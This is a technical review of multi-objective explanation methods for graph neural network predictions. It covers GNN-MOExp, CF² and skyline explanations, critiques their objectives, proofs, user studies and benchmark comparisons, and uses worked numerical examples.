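Exhaustive search can also find Pareto-optimal explanations of graph neural networks if the explanations are very small. GNN-MOExp, the method introduced in *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021), searches exhaustively for subgraphs that reproduce a prediction and contain a part that the prediction depends on.

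One of the test graphs is Cora, which contains 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations. The network predicts each paper's research area, one of seven, from the words in the paper and in those around it. In each layer of the network, every node receives a message from each of its neighbours, typically the list of numbers that currently describes that neighbour. The network adds or averages these messages and applies trained weights to the result, which gives the node a new list. After one layer, a paper's list reflects the papers it is linked to, and after two it also reflects the papers linked to those. The network then turns the final list into a probability for each research area. The experiments use two layers, so papers more than two links away cannot affect a prediction and the search can ignore them.

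### Simulatability and counterfactual relevance

For each prediction, GNN-MOExp looks for two subgraphs that contain the target node. The first, $G_s$, is the explanation. The second, $\tilde{G}_s$, is what remains after removing part of $G_s$ and serves as the counterfactual.

The first objective, simulatability, compares the probabilities $y$ that the model predicts on the full graph with the probabilities $y'$ that it predicts on $G_s$ alone:

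$$\nu(G_s) = -\left[\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,y') + \mathrm{KL}(y'\,\|\,y)\right] = -\sum_c (y_c - y'_c)\ln\frac{y_c}{y'_c}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its value depends on which distribution comes first, so Liu and colleagues add the divergences in both directions. The best score is 0. In a two-class problem where the full graph gives the predicted class a probability of 0.90, a subgraph that gives it 0.80 scores about −0.08, and one that gives it 0.30 scores about −1.83.

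"Simulatability" usually means that a person can work out the model's output from an explanation. This formula, which involves no person, measures faithfulness and is a graded version of the factual condition.

The second objective, counterfactual relevance, is the change in that score per removed element:

$$|\mu(G_s, \tilde{G}_s)| = \frac{|\nu(G_s) - \nu(\tilde{G}_s)|}{|\Delta|}$$

Here $|\Delta|$ is the number of elements removed. If removing one node takes the probability from 0.80 to 0.30, the relevance is about 1.75. If the same drop requires removing two nodes, the relevance is 0.87. Without the division, removing everything except the target would often get the highest score.

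GNN-MOExp removes part of the explanation and runs the model on what remains of it, whereas the usual counterfactual condition removes the explanation from the full graph. If either of two transaction patterns is enough for the label "illicit" and $G_s$ contains only one, breaking that pattern gives a high relevance, although it would not change the prediction on the full graph.

Because of the absolute value, relevance can also be high when removing a node improves the explanation. If $G_s$ scores −1.0 and removing one misleading node raises the score to −0.1, the relevance is 0.9. Such an improvement is impossible when $G_s$ reproduces the prediction perfectly, so counterfactual relevance is easiest to interpret when simulatability is high.

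### Searching all the small trees

GNN-MOExp allows at most $C$ nodes in an explanation, because people can only keep a few things in mind at once. It also forbids cycles, to avoid circular reasoning. In the paper's example, Alice is a database researcher because she cited Bob, who is a database researcher because he cited Alice. A connected graph without cycles is a tree, so an explanation with four nodes has exactly three edges. But if a model relies on a cycle, no permitted explanation can show the whole cycle.

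The depth-first search starts with the target node and adds edges one at a time, each touching the current subgraph, until it reaches the size limit. Then it goes back a step and tries another edge. A fixed order of the edges ensures that it visits each subgraph only once. The search runs the model on every subgraph and stores the scores, so it can compute counterfactual relevance without running the model again. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it can be used when the model's parameters are private.

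According to the paper, each subgraph serves as a counterfactual for the larger subgraphs that the search builds from it. If the code works this way, it misses some pairs of subgraph and counterfactual. Suppose the target has neighbours $a$ and $b$, and the search adds $a$ first and then $b$. It then tests removing $b$, or both, but never $a$ alone. The result would be Pareto-optimal only among the pairs the search tested.

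Liu and colleagues give the worst-case complexity as exponential in the number of nodes, $O(e^n)$, which occurs when every node is linked to every other. The number of trees to search depends heavily on the size limit. In a fully linked graph of 100 nodes, about 2.5 million four-node trees contain the target, compared with about 470 million five-node trees. Real graphs are usually much sparser, and on the citation networks Cora and Citeseer the search averaged at most about three seconds per target. But these are two of the sparsest graphs in the experiments, with three to four edges per node. One of the Amazon product graphs has 42 edges per node, and the paper gives no running times for it.

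### Choosing one explanation by its ranks

The search can find many Pareto-optimal pairs, but GNN-MOExp returns only one. It ranks all pairs by simulatability and again by counterfactual relevance, with 1 as the best rank, and selects the pair with the lowest sum of ranks. Using ranks avoids adding raw scores, whose ranges differ between the two objectives and across target nodes.

For the four invented explanations A, B, C and D, with faithfulness and conciseness as the measures, the ranks are as follows.

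| Explanation | Faithfulness (rank) | Conciseness (rank) | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 (1) | 0.1 (4) | 5 |
| B | 0.5 (2) | 0.4 (2) | 4 |
| C | 0.1 (4) | 0.9 (1) | 5 |
| D | 0.4 (3) | 0.3 (3) | 6 |

The rule selects B, which no weighted sum of the scores would select.

The selected pair is always Pareto-optimal. If another pair dominated it, that pair would rank no worse on either measure and better on one, so its sum of ranks would be lower and the rule would have selected it instead.

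The proof assumes that equal scores get equal ranks. Ties are common here, because every pair that shares the same $G_s$ has the same simulatability. If the code broke ties arbitrarily, two counterfactuals of one explanation could get ranks of 1 and 2 for simulatability and 2 and 1 for relevance. Their rank sums would be equal, and the rule might return the one with lower relevance, even though the other dominates it.

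Liu and colleagues say the rule has the advantage of finding a Pareto-optimal pair without computing the front, which they say takes time proportional to the square of the number of candidates. The advantage is small with only two measures, because sorting the candidates on one measure and going through them once finds the whole front. Qiu and colleagues later complained that the method gives no control over the number of explanations. It returned about 200 subgraphs in their tests, so they seem to have used the whole set rather than the rank rule.

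### The user study

Liu and colleagues rejected a weighted sum partly because its weight is hard to choose, and partly because they think a high score on one objective cannot make up for a low score on the other. Their evidence is a user study. However, a sum of ranks also lets a high score make up for a low one.

They took five papers from Cora and made two explanatory subgraphs for each, one with low simulatability and one with high. Each of these ten cases showed the full neighbourhood, the explanation and two counterfactuals that differed in relevance, all with histograms of the predicted probabilities. The participants had experience with Google Scholar, and the survey presented the task as an evaluation of a search engine. They rated on a five-point scale

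- how well the explanation reproduced the original prediction;
- how important each of the two removed parts was (two questions); and
- how far they would accept the probabilities if they came from the explanation rather than the full graph.

The researchers excluded one person who gave the same answer to every question. This left 10 people and 100 ratings per question.

Participants gave explanations with high simulatability much higher acceptance ratings, by about 1.3 standard deviations (|t| = 6.4, with 50 ratings in each group). An analysis of variance showed a strong interaction between the two objectives (p < 0.00001), with the highest acceptance when both were high. Participants also considered the removed part with higher counterfactual relevance more important (p < 0.01). Some explanations with low simulatability were still accepted, with ratings of 4 or 5.

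These p-values were calculated as if the ratings were independent, but each person gave ten ratings, and all the ratings concern the same five papers. A more cautious test would count people or papers instead. A sign test would give p = 0.002 if all ten people preferred the more simulatable explanations on average, but p = 0.06 if the preference held for all five papers. So the study may be evidence of how other people would rate these papers, but it provides little evidence about other predictions.

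Other user studies of graph explanations deal with this better. *GnnXemplar* (2025) compared text with drawn subgraphs and reported not only the 300 individual choices but also that 45 of the 60 participants chose text more often. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gave each participant 10 questions from a pool of 32, which covers more predictions. But small samples are still common. For example, *GraphXAIN* (2024) surveyed 20 researchers and practitioners.

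The interaction is harder to believe than the effect of simulatability. Participants gave one acceptance rating per case, after seeing both the high-relevance and low-relevance counterfactuals. Liu and colleagues do not explain how they assigned each rating to one level of relevance.

The effect of simulatability is also partly due to the study's design. Simulatability measures how similar the histograms for the full graph and the explanation are, and participants could see both. The result shows that people are more willing to accept a substitute that gives nearly the same answer, but not that they understood the model better. Testing that would require asking them to predict the model's output.

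### Is the removed part "the cause"?

Participants tended to see a part with high counterfactual relevance as the cause of the prediction, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may not be, because of confounders, variables that influence both a supposed cause and the outcome. Suppose the target is linked to paper 1, which is linked to paper 2. Paper 2 can affect the prediction only through paper 1. But the target's features also reach paper 1 in the first layer and come back in the second, so they influence both the message from paper 1 and the final prediction. Liu and colleagues conclude that the effect of removing paper 2 needs adjusting for such variables.

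The advice not to speak of "the cause" is sound, but confounding doesn't seem to be the right reason for it. Confounding is a problem when we only observe that two things occur together. Here we delete paper 2, leave the rest of the subgraph unchanged and run the model again, so any change in the prediction is an effect of the deletion. But we can't conclude that paper 2 is the only cause, or that deleting it from the full graph would have the same effect.

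### Results on nine graphs

The experiments cover nine graphs of citations, social networks, Amazon products and co-authorship. The table gives average scores for Cora and for the co-authorship graph Coauthor-C. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Simulatability, Cora | Counterfactual relevance, Cora | Simulatability, Coauthor-C | Counterfactual relevance, Coauthor-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
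| Random edges | −0.196 | 0.240 | −0.216 | 0.183 |
| Gradient | −0.530 | 0.330 | −0.745 | 0.568 |
| GNNExplainer | −0.213 | 0.225 | −0.245 | 0.184 |
| Shapley | −0.256 | 0.615 | −0.097 | 0.268 |
| Balanced ranks | −0.108 | 0.455 | −0.411 | 0.457 |
| GNN-MOExp | −0.049 | 0.467 | −0.038 | 0.263 |

GNNExplainer, a popular method, learns which edges to keep so that the prediction stays the same. According to the paper, the Shapley baseline picks the explanation and the removed part with the highest counterfactual relevance. "Balanced ranks" uses the same search as GNN-MOExp but picks the pair whose two ranks are most alike. This can select a poor pair, because one that ranks 500th on both measures is perfectly balanced.

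In the earlier two-class example, if the full graph gives a probability of 0.90, a score of −0.049 corresponds to a probability of about 0.82 on the subgraph, and −0.213 to about 0.73.

GNN-MOExp had the best simulatability on all nine graphs but never the best counterfactual relevance. The Shapley baseline had the best relevance on the three citation graphs, and either the gradient or balanced ranks did on the other six. The abstract's claim that GNN-MOExp's explanations dominate the single-objective baselines is therefore too strong. They dominate GNNExplainer's on every graph, but on Coauthor-C the gradient, Shapley, balanced ranks and GNN-MOExp are all Pareto-optimal. Some of the high relevance scores may come from the absolute value, which rewards removing a misleading part from a poor explanation. For example, the gradient's explanations on Coauthor-C were highly relevant but very unfaithful.

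The advantage over GNNExplainer is also less impressive than it looks, because random edges had better simulatability than GNNExplainer on Cora and at least five other graphs. GNNExplainer weights edges but doesn't search for the best small tree, so the researchers built a tree from its weights by repeatedly adding the heaviest neighbouring edge. GNN-MOExp scored every permitted tree with the same measures used in the comparison, so it was bound to do well.

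On Citeseer, raising the subgraph size limit $C$ improved simulatability and lowered counterfactual relevance. A higher limit adds candidates without removing any, so the best available score on each measure cannot fall. The decline must come from the rank rule, which selected more faithful but less relevant pairs as the number of candidates grew. Liu and colleagues kept $C$ at 5 or below because they consider larger subgraphs too complicated for people, and they list 4 as their setting. A higher limit would also have made the search much slower.

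They argue that their explanations are more robust than gradient-based ones. In their example, two neighbours send messages that cancel out. Changing both messages so that they still cancel leaves the prediction unchanged but makes a gradient-based explanation treat one of these neighbours as important. A subgraph with only the relevant neighbours still reproduces the prediction perfectly. But when they tested robustness by adding a link to the target, their explanations changed by up to nearly two edges on average, which is not very robust for trees with at most three edges.

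### CF²: one objective instead of two

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, also want explanations that are both factual and counterfactual, but their method, CF², adds the two goals together. They illustrate the need for both with a molecule that a model classifies as mutagenic because it contains nitrobenzene, a ring of carbon atoms with a nitro group attached. A purely factual method returned the nitrobenzene along with unnecessary edges from other rings. A purely counterfactual method returned three edges, enough to break the structure but not to show what it was. (GNN-MOExp could not return the whole structure either, because it forbids cycles.)

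CF² gives every edge and every node feature a number that says how far to keep it. With $M$ for the edge numbers and $F$ for the feature numbers, it minimises

$$\lVert M\rVert_1 + \lVert F\rVert_1 + \lambda\left[\alpha L_f + (1-\alpha)L_c\right].$$

The first two terms penalise size. The factual loss $L_f$ is zero once the original class is at least 0.5 more probable than every other class when the model is given only the explanation. The counterfactual loss $L_c$ is zero once another class is at least 0.5 more probable than the original one when the model is given the rest of the graph. After optimisation, CF² keeps the edges and features with numbers above 0.5. Unlike GNN-MOExp, it removes the explanation from the full graph.

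Each choice of $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ gives the user one explanation. Tan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.6, which slightly favours the factual goal, and chose $\lambda$ to bring the size penalty and the losses to a similar scale. Their values of $\lambda$ ranged from 20 to 1,000 across datasets, so a weight that works for one dataset may not work for another.

CF² was tested on molecules selected so that nitrobenzene perfectly separated the two classes. The table gives the share of explanations that were sufficient (they preserved the prediction on their own) and the share that were necessary (removing them changed the prediction).

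| Method | Sufficient | Necessary | Average number of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer (factual) | 97% | 72% | 15.0 |
| CF-GNNExplainer (counterfactual) | 7% | 96% | 7.7 |
| CF² | 100% | 97% | 15.0 |

CF² dominates GNNExplainer here if we ignore the rounding in size. CF-GNNExplainer remains Pareto-optimal because its explanations are half as large. The test favours CF², which optimises versions of the first two measures. The gap was smaller when Tan and colleagues compared the explanations with the actual nitrobenzene structure, with CF² getting an F1 score of 73% and GNNExplainer 69%. The F1 score combines the share of returned edges that are correct and the share of correct edges that are returned.

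Tan and colleagues report that any value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is better than either extreme, and that the exact value matters little. *GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023) compared CF² at the counterfactual extreme, $\alpha = 0$, with CF-GNNExplainer. On three graphs, CF² did worse in eight of nine comparisons of success, size and accuracy. Kosan, Verma and colleagues suggest that the size penalty dominates the objective, so changing $\alpha$ has little effect. This would also explain why Tan and colleagues found $\alpha$ unimportant. But a dominant size penalty should produce small explanations, and those from CF² were three to five times as large as CF-GNNExplainer's, so something else probably contributed.

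More recent tests in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) found a different weakness. CF² usually returned small explanations but often failed to change the prediction. On Cora it succeeded for 4% of papers, whereas CF-GNNExplainer succeeded for all of them. CF² explanations averaged 1.2 edges and CF-GNNExplainer's averaged 2.7, but these averages include only successes, so a method that succeeds only in easy cases will look concise. The study mentions GNN-MOExp but does not test it.

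Exhaustive search can establish when no counterfactual exists. *RACE* (Yao and Zhao, 2026) makes it practical by deleting whole types of link, such as all co-authorship links, instead of single edges. With ten types there are only 1,024 combinations, and trying them all took about ten seconds. For each prediction, the method returns the smallest set of types whose deletion changes it, or reports that there is none. Such a set existed for only 17% to 33% of predictions in the main tests. Deleting certain types of link changed some predictions that deleting all of them did not, so a search that tried only the largest deletion would have missed these counterfactuals.

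## Three or more objectives: skyline explanations

CF² and GNN-MOExp have fixed objectives, so users can't choose to optimize a different quality. RoboGExp's requirements are also fixed, but it adds a third. Its subgraphs must be factual, counterfactual and unaffected by a limited number of changes to the graph's edges. With skyline explanations, the user chooses the measures and the number of subgraphs, and the method looks for a set that represents the trade-offs among those measures.

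### The money-laundering example

In the Bitcoin example from Qiu and colleagues, a law-enforcement agency wants to know which transactions account for the label "illicit", to compare them with known money-laundering methods. In a peel chain, the launderer passes a large sum through a long sequence of transactions and at each step splits off a small amount to exchange for ordinary currency. In a spindle, the launderer creates many shadow addresses and sends small amounts along long paths through them to a single destination.

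In this example, each of the older methods gives the agency an incomplete explanation. GNNExplainer returns the address and most of its direct neighbours, which preserves the label but leaves out influential addresses further away. CF-GNNExplainer includes those addresses but needs a much larger subgraph to change the label. PGExplainer, which trains a separate network to select edges, returns a subgraph too small to show any pattern. CF² usually shows at most one pattern. The skyline explanation has three subgraphs, selected for fidelity+, fidelity− and conciseness. One shows a peel chain, one shows a spindle, and one shows both combined.

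The example is an illustration, not an experiment, and it overstates the link between trade-offs and patterns. None of the three measures gives a subgraph a higher score for showing a new pattern. Peel chains of 5, 8 and 12 edges could all be Pareto-optimal if the longer ones had better fidelity, and the agency would then see one pattern three times. A spindle that scored slightly worse than a peel chain on every measure would be dominated, so the agency would never see it.

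### Why the set needs a limit

A skyline query specifies the graph, the GNN, the target node, the measures and the limit $k$. The answer is a set of at most $k$ subgraphs. Each subgraph is factual or counterfactual, and no other candidate dominates it.

Without a limit, the answer grows quickly as the user adds measures. Take 1,000 candidates whose scores on two measures are random and independent, and sort them from best to worst on the first measure. The $i$-th candidate is undominated only if it beats all the candidates before it on the second measure, and the chance of that is $1/i$. The expected number of undominated candidates is therefore

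$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{1000} \approx 7.5.$$

With a third measure, the $i$-th candidate is undominated if no earlier candidate is better on both of the other two measures, which means it belongs to the two-measure Pareto set of the first $i$ candidates. That set has $H_i = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{i}$ members on average, so the chance that the $i$-th candidate is one of them is $H_i/i$. Summing these chances gives about 29 undominated candidates. The same reasoning gives about 76 for four measures and 157 for five.

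Experiments on artificial optimisation problems fit this calculation. In random sets of ten solutions, *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) found that about 30% were undominated with two objectives, 50% with three and more than 70% with four. If scores were independent, the expected shares would be 29%, 51% and 69%. With six or more objectives, the share was above 90%, so dominance ruled out few solutions. The share also rises with the number of objectives in much larger sets of solutions. According to a summary in *Balancing Pareto Front exploration of Non-dominated Tournament Genetic Algorithm (B-NTGA)* (2024), fewer than 5% of the solutions to such problems were Pareto-optimal with two objectives, compared with about half with seven.

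Explainability measures are not independent, however. If two measures agree, fewer candidates stay on the skyline, and if they rank the candidates in exactly opposite orders, every candidate stays. Fidelity and conciseness often conflict, so a typical skyline query may return more than 29 candidates.

In tests by Qiu and colleagues, GNN-MOExp produced about 200 subgraphs, a practical example of a set with no size limit. Qiu and colleagues write that the method does not control the size of explanations, but this confuses the size of each explanation with the number of explanations in the set. Liu and colleagues, who developed GNN-MOExp, do cap the number of nodes in each subgraph. They also return only one final explanation, so the 200 subgraphs must come from an earlier stage.

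Even for that stage, 200 is surprisingly large. GNN-MOExp has only two objectives, and a million candidates with independent scores would include only about 14 that are undominated. Either the two objectives conflicted strongly in these tests, or many candidates had tied scores, or the count included dominated candidates.

### Dominance power

When more than $k$ candidates are undominated, the query needs a rule for choosing among them. Qiu and colleagues choose the set with the greatest dominance power, which is the number of candidates that at least one member of the set dominates. A candidate that several members dominate counts only once.

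The invented explanations A, B and C again have faithfulness and conciseness scores of (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the search also produced 290 candidates whose scores are spread evenly over the region these three dominate.

| Set | Candidates dominated |
|---|---|
| A | 90 |
| B | 200 |
| C | 90 |
| A and B | 240 |
| A and C | 170 |
| B and C | 250 |

A user who asks for one explanation gets B, and a user who asks for two gets B and C. These counts are proportional to the sets' hypervolumes, because counting evenly spread candidates amounts to measuring an area. Unlike hypervolume, dominance power needs no reference point and stays the same if we rescale a measure without changing the order of its scores.

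However, the best pair depends on which inferior candidates the search happens to generate. If the search adds 100 subgraphs that are each slightly worse than A, the best pair becomes A and B, with a dominance power of 340 against 250 for B and C. The three explanations haven't changed, and A enters the selection only because it dominates the added subgraphs.

Finding the best set of $k$ explanations is NP-hard with three measures, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. According to Qiu and colleagues, this holds even when the number of candidates is modest, so the difficulty doesn't come only from the large number of subgraphs in a graph. They start from a known hard problem, choosing $k$ representative points from a collection of points with three coordinates, and translate it into a skyline query.

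The printed proof has a gap. It uses conciseness as one of the three measures but compares only single edges, which all have the same conciseness. The other two measures then have to represent three coordinates, which they generally can't do without changing which points dominate which. The result probably still holds, because users can choose any measures and three suitable ones could represent the coordinates directly. It also matters little for small fronts, because a computer can check all of the roughly 20 million ways to choose 10 explanations from 29.

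### Removing edges from the outside in

The harder practical problem is finding good candidates in the first place. The main algorithm, ASX-OP, starts with the target's neighbourhood, up to as many links away as the GNN has layers. This neighbourhood by itself preserves the output, so it is already a factual explanation, though usually a very large one. The algorithm shrinks it as follows:

1. Try removing each edge in the outermost hop. Each removal gives a candidate.
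2. Run the model on the candidate alone and on the graph without it. Discard the candidate if it is neither factual nor counterfactual.
3. Score the candidate on the chosen measures and compare it with the earlier candidates, ignoring differences within a tolerance $\epsilon$.
4. If no earlier candidate dominates it and the answer has fewer than $k$ members, add it. If the answer is full, find the member that dominates the fewest candidates, and replace it only if the set's dominance power rises by a factor of at least $1 + 1/k$.
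5. Remove another edge from a promising candidate. When the outermost hop has no edges left, continue with the next hop inwards.

With $k = 10$, for example, a set that dominates 200 candidates changes only if the replacement brings the total to at least 220. The algorithm always has a current answer, so the user can stop it at any time.

This procedure examines very few of the possible subgraphs. An outer hop with 30 edges has more than a billion subsets, but removing one edge at a time and testing every possible next removal produces at most 465 candidates. The algorithm chooses the removal with the smallest average loss across all the measures, which weights them equally. The user does not have to choose weights for the final selection, but the search still uses equal weights, so changing the units of a measure can change which subgraphs it reaches.

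The order of removal also restricts the shape of the candidates. The printed algorithm keeps every edge in the inner hops while it removes edges from the outer hop. If an address has 40 direct links and a peel chain runs through one of them, any candidate that follows the chain to the second hop also contains the other 39 links. The algorithm therefore could not isolate the chain, even though peel chains partly motivated the method. The ASX-I variant starts from the target and adds edges outwards, so it can follow a single path.

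ASX-I tends to find small factual subgraphs first, while ASX-OP tends to find larger counterfactual ones first. This matters to a user who stops the search before it finishes.

### Approximate dominance

The tolerance $\epsilon$ keeps near-duplicates from filling the answer. With all measures arranged so that higher is better, explanation $G'$ approximately dominates $G$ if

$$\phi(G) \leq (1+\epsilon)\,\phi(G') \quad \text{for every measure } \phi,$$

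and $G'$ is at least as good as $G$ on one measure without the tolerance. Compare B, which scores (0.5, 0.4), with a similar explanation E, which scores (0.52, 0.38). Neither dominates the other in the ordinary sense. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, B approximately dominates E, because 0.52 is below 0.55 and 0.38 is below 0.4. E approximately dominates B too, so either can stand for both.

The tolerance also limits how much work it takes to keep the comparison up to date. If scores range from 0.1 to 1, steps of 10% divide each measure into 25 bands, so three measures give 25³ = 15,625 combinations. A tolerance of 0.5 leaves 6 bands per measure and 216 combinations. Each additional measure multiplies the total by its number of bands, so the method suits a handful of measures rather than dozens.

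A relative tolerance makes sense only for positive scores. Fidelity+ is zero when removing a subgraph has no effect, and negative when removing it makes the model more confident. If the score is zero, even a 50% tolerance allows no difference. Such measures need rescaling first, and the choice of scale affects which explanations count as near-duplicates.

### What the guarantees cover

Qiu and colleagues claim that every candidate the algorithm has verified is approximately dominated by some member of the final set. This claim cannot hold for every $k$ and $\epsilon$. With a tolerance of 0.1, none of A, B and C approximately dominates another, so no two of them can cover all three. A user who wants full coverage has to accept a larger set or a looser tolerance.

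The second guarantee is that the final set has at least a quarter of the greatest possible dominance power for a set of its size. If the best ten explanations would dominate 800 of the verified candidates, the algorithm's ten should dominate at least 200. Because the comparison includes only candidates that the algorithm verified, the guarantee holds even if the search never generates a much better subgraph. It therefore isn't evidence that the answer is close to the Pareto front of all subgraphs.

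The proof of this guarantee also appears incomplete. It relies on a result about choosing among sets that arrive one at a time, where the contents of each set are known on arrival. A subgraph's dominance power, however, can grow as the search finds more candidates that it dominates. Suppose $k = 1$ and each candidate counts as covering itself, as in the paper's worked example. The algorithm keeps the first candidate, X. The second, Y, neither dominates X nor is dominated by it. Replacing X with Y wouldn't double the total of 1, so the algorithm rejects Y. If Y alone dominates the next 20 candidates, Y covers 21 and X still covers 1, but the procedure as printed never reconsiders Y.

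This is simple to fix because the algorithm already stores all the verified candidates and their dominance relations. At the end, it could build the set from scratch by repeatedly adding the candidate that dominates the most candidates not yet covered. A standard result for coverage problems guarantees that this achieves at least 63% of the maximum coverage.

### Making the set more diverse

Dominance power considers only scores, so it can select several subgraphs that look almost the same. A second algorithm, DSX, replaces it with a diversity score:

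$$\alpha \cdot \text{coverage} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{sum of pairwise distances}.$$

Coverage is the share of the neighbourhood's nodes that appear in at least one chosen subgraph. The distance between two subgraphs measures how much their embeddings differ, where an embedding is a list of numbers representing a subgraph's position and structure in the graph. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. This measure comes closer to what the law-enforcement agency needs, since a peel chain and a spindle in different parts of the network would add to both coverage and distance.

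DSX examines candidates in the same order as ASX-OP. It adds an undominated candidate if the gain in diversity is at least

$$\frac{(1+\epsilon)/2 - \text{current diversity}}{k - \text{current number of subgraphs}},$$

and it stops when it has $k$ subgraphs.

Summing the distances rather than averaging them weakens the test. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, and three subgraphs cover 60% of the neighbourhood, with each pair differing by 0.3. Their diversity is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. This exceeds 0.55, so the required gain is negative, and DSX accepts the next undominated candidates even if they are nearly identical to the ones it has. With ten subgraphs, the sum includes 45 distances, whereas coverage cannot exceed 1. Averaging the distances would keep the two terms on similar scales.

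Qiu and colleagues state that DSX achieves at least $\tfrac{1}{2} - \epsilon$ of the maximum diversity. Their proof requires the score to be submodular, meaning that a new member adds no more to a set than to any smaller set within it. Coverage has this property, but the sum of pairwise distances does not. If every pair of subgraphs differs by 1, the second subgraph adds 1 to the sum, the third adds 2 and the fourth adds 3. The guarantee therefore doesn't follow from the proof, although DSX may still work well in practice.

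Two case studies show what the diverse sets look like. In a network of products that Amazon customers bought together, a GNN labelled one product "PC Gaming". GNNExplainer linked the label to computer components. DSX returned two subgraphs, one that also included monitors and another that included laptops and accessories. In a network of Facebook pages, PGExplainer returned a small subgraph for a page labelled as a politician's, while DSX showed links to government bodies, television shows and companies.

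The sets clearly contain more information, but the researchers supplied the interpretation. They read the first Amazon subgraph as a sign of gamers who want fast monitors, and the second as a sign that the product is a gaming laptop in need of maintenance. The GNN's inputs are only word counts from reviews and links between products, and showing that a subgraph preserves the GNN's output is not enough to support either interpretation.

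### Three ways to score a set

The main experiments compare ASX-OP, ASX-I and DSX with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, CF² and GNN-MOExp. The measures are fidelity+, fidelity− and conciseness, and the skyline methods return up to ten subgraphs. Qiu and colleagues score the results with three indicators of set quality, adapted from the literature on multi-objective optimisation:

- The Integrated Preference Function (IPF), in their version, is the average of all the measures over all the subgraphs in the set. Higher is better.
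- Inverted Generational Distance (IGD) starts by pooling the subgraphs from all the methods and taking the $k$ best on each measure as references. It then averages the distance from each reference to the closest score in the set. Lower is better.
- Maximum Spread (MS) divides the set's best score on a measure by the best score that any method achieved. Higher is better.

On the citation graph Cora, ASX-OP's IPF was 1.34 times GNNExplainer's, 1.51 times PGExplainer's, 1.79 times GNN-MOExp's and 2.81 times CF²'s. The skyline methods had the best IGD on every dataset in that comparison and recovered about 90% of the references. They also produced the best subgraph on each of the three measures.

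These indicators don't test what makes a skyline explanation different from other explanations. We can see this by applying them to A, B and C, with A as the reference for faithfulness and C as the reference for conciseness. The last column gives the hypervolume for comparison.

| Set | IPF | IGD | MS, faithfulness | MS, conciseness | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
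| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| A and C | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| A, B and C | 0.48 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

Adding B to A and C lowers the IPF and leaves the other two indicators unchanged. Yet a Pareto set is supposed to include B, the balanced explanation that a weighted sum misses. IPF is a weighted sum with equal weights, so a method could maximise it by returning only the subgraph with the highest total. IGD and MS, as defined here, are computed one measure at a time and improve when a set contains the extremes. Only hypervolume improves when B is added, so it would have been a better test.

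The comparison also favours the skyline methods in several ways. They are the only methods that select subgraphs on the same three measures that the indicators use. The pool of references consists of the compared methods' own outputs. GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and CF² contribute only one subgraph each, so at least seven of the ten references on any measure come from GNN-MOExp or the three skyline methods. A good IGD means that a method did well relative to this pool, which may itself be far from the true front. A method that returns ten subgraphs also has ten times as many chances at a high Maximum Spread as a method that returns one.

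On Cora, the skyline methods still had better IPF and IGD scores than the other methods when they returned only one subgraph, which partly answers the objection about set size. Returning one subgraph removes the advantage of having more attempts, but not the advantage of selecting on the measures that determine the score.

For GNN-MOExp, how its output is scored matters more. IPF averages over everything a method returns, so a few excellent subgraphs in a set of about 200 barely change its score. A fairer comparison would have used the single explanation that the rank rule selects, or the best ten of the 200 by dominance power.

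Some of the ratios are also hard to interpret. Qiu and colleagues report that GNN-MOExp reached at most 3% of the best fidelity− score on Cora. Lower fidelity− is better, so if the ratio uses raw values, it could come from probability drops of only 0.001 and 0.033. Both subgraphs would then preserve nearly all of the model's confidence.

### Running times

The evidence on speed is stronger. ASX-OP and DSX were faster on average than all four of the older methods:

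| Compared with | ASX-OP | DSX |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 2.05 times as fast | 1.62 times as fast |
| PGExplainer | 4.46 | 3.61 |
| GNN-MOExp | 6.81 | 5.51 |
| CF² | 9.73 | 7.88 |

The times for GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and CF² include training, which the skyline methods do not need. ASX-OP took around 150 seconds on a Facebook graph with 22,470 nodes and 342,004 edges, while CF² and GNN-MOExp ran out of memory or time on the larger graphs. Asking for more explanations adds comparisons, but on Cora the skyline methods still took at most 23 seconds with up to 25 subgraphs per answer.

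A parallel version called ParaSX handles many queries at once by grouping target nodes whose neighbourhoods overlap and sharing calculations within each group. It was on average 1.8 times as fast as a version that divides the queries at random. Qiu and colleagues ran it on an artificial graph with about a billion nodes and six billion edges. Each query uses only the target's neighbourhood, so a target with thousands of direct links in a small graph could be harder to explain than one with five links in a graph of a billion nodes.

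Part of the saving comes from reusing estimates. When two targets share an edge, ParaSX estimates the effect of removing it for the first target and applies the same estimate to the second. But an edge that matters to one prediction may be irrelevant to another, so the second search may remove edges in a poor order. The experiments with ParaSX measure time, not how much this reuse lowers the quality of the explanations.

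### No test with people

Neither the paper nor its appendix includes a test with people. The claim that skyline explanations help law-enforcement agencies is based on the Bitcoin illustration, and the claim that they are more comprehensive is based on the indicators and case studies.

The appendix recommends ASX-OP for users who "think slow" and want detailed counterfactual explanations, and ASX-I for users who "think fast" and want small factual ones. The idea comes from Liu and colleagues, who applied the psychological distinction between quick intuition and slow deliberation to graph explanations. But they proposed that the same person does both, first checking quickly whether an explanation reproduces the prediction and only then reasoning about what would happen without part of it. Their study of ten people did not sort participants into fast and slow thinkers or measure how long they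 took. Participants also saw only one explanation at a time, so the study doesn't show whether an investigator would understand a prediction better after reading ten subgraphs than after reading one.

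## Explanation size and what people can inspect

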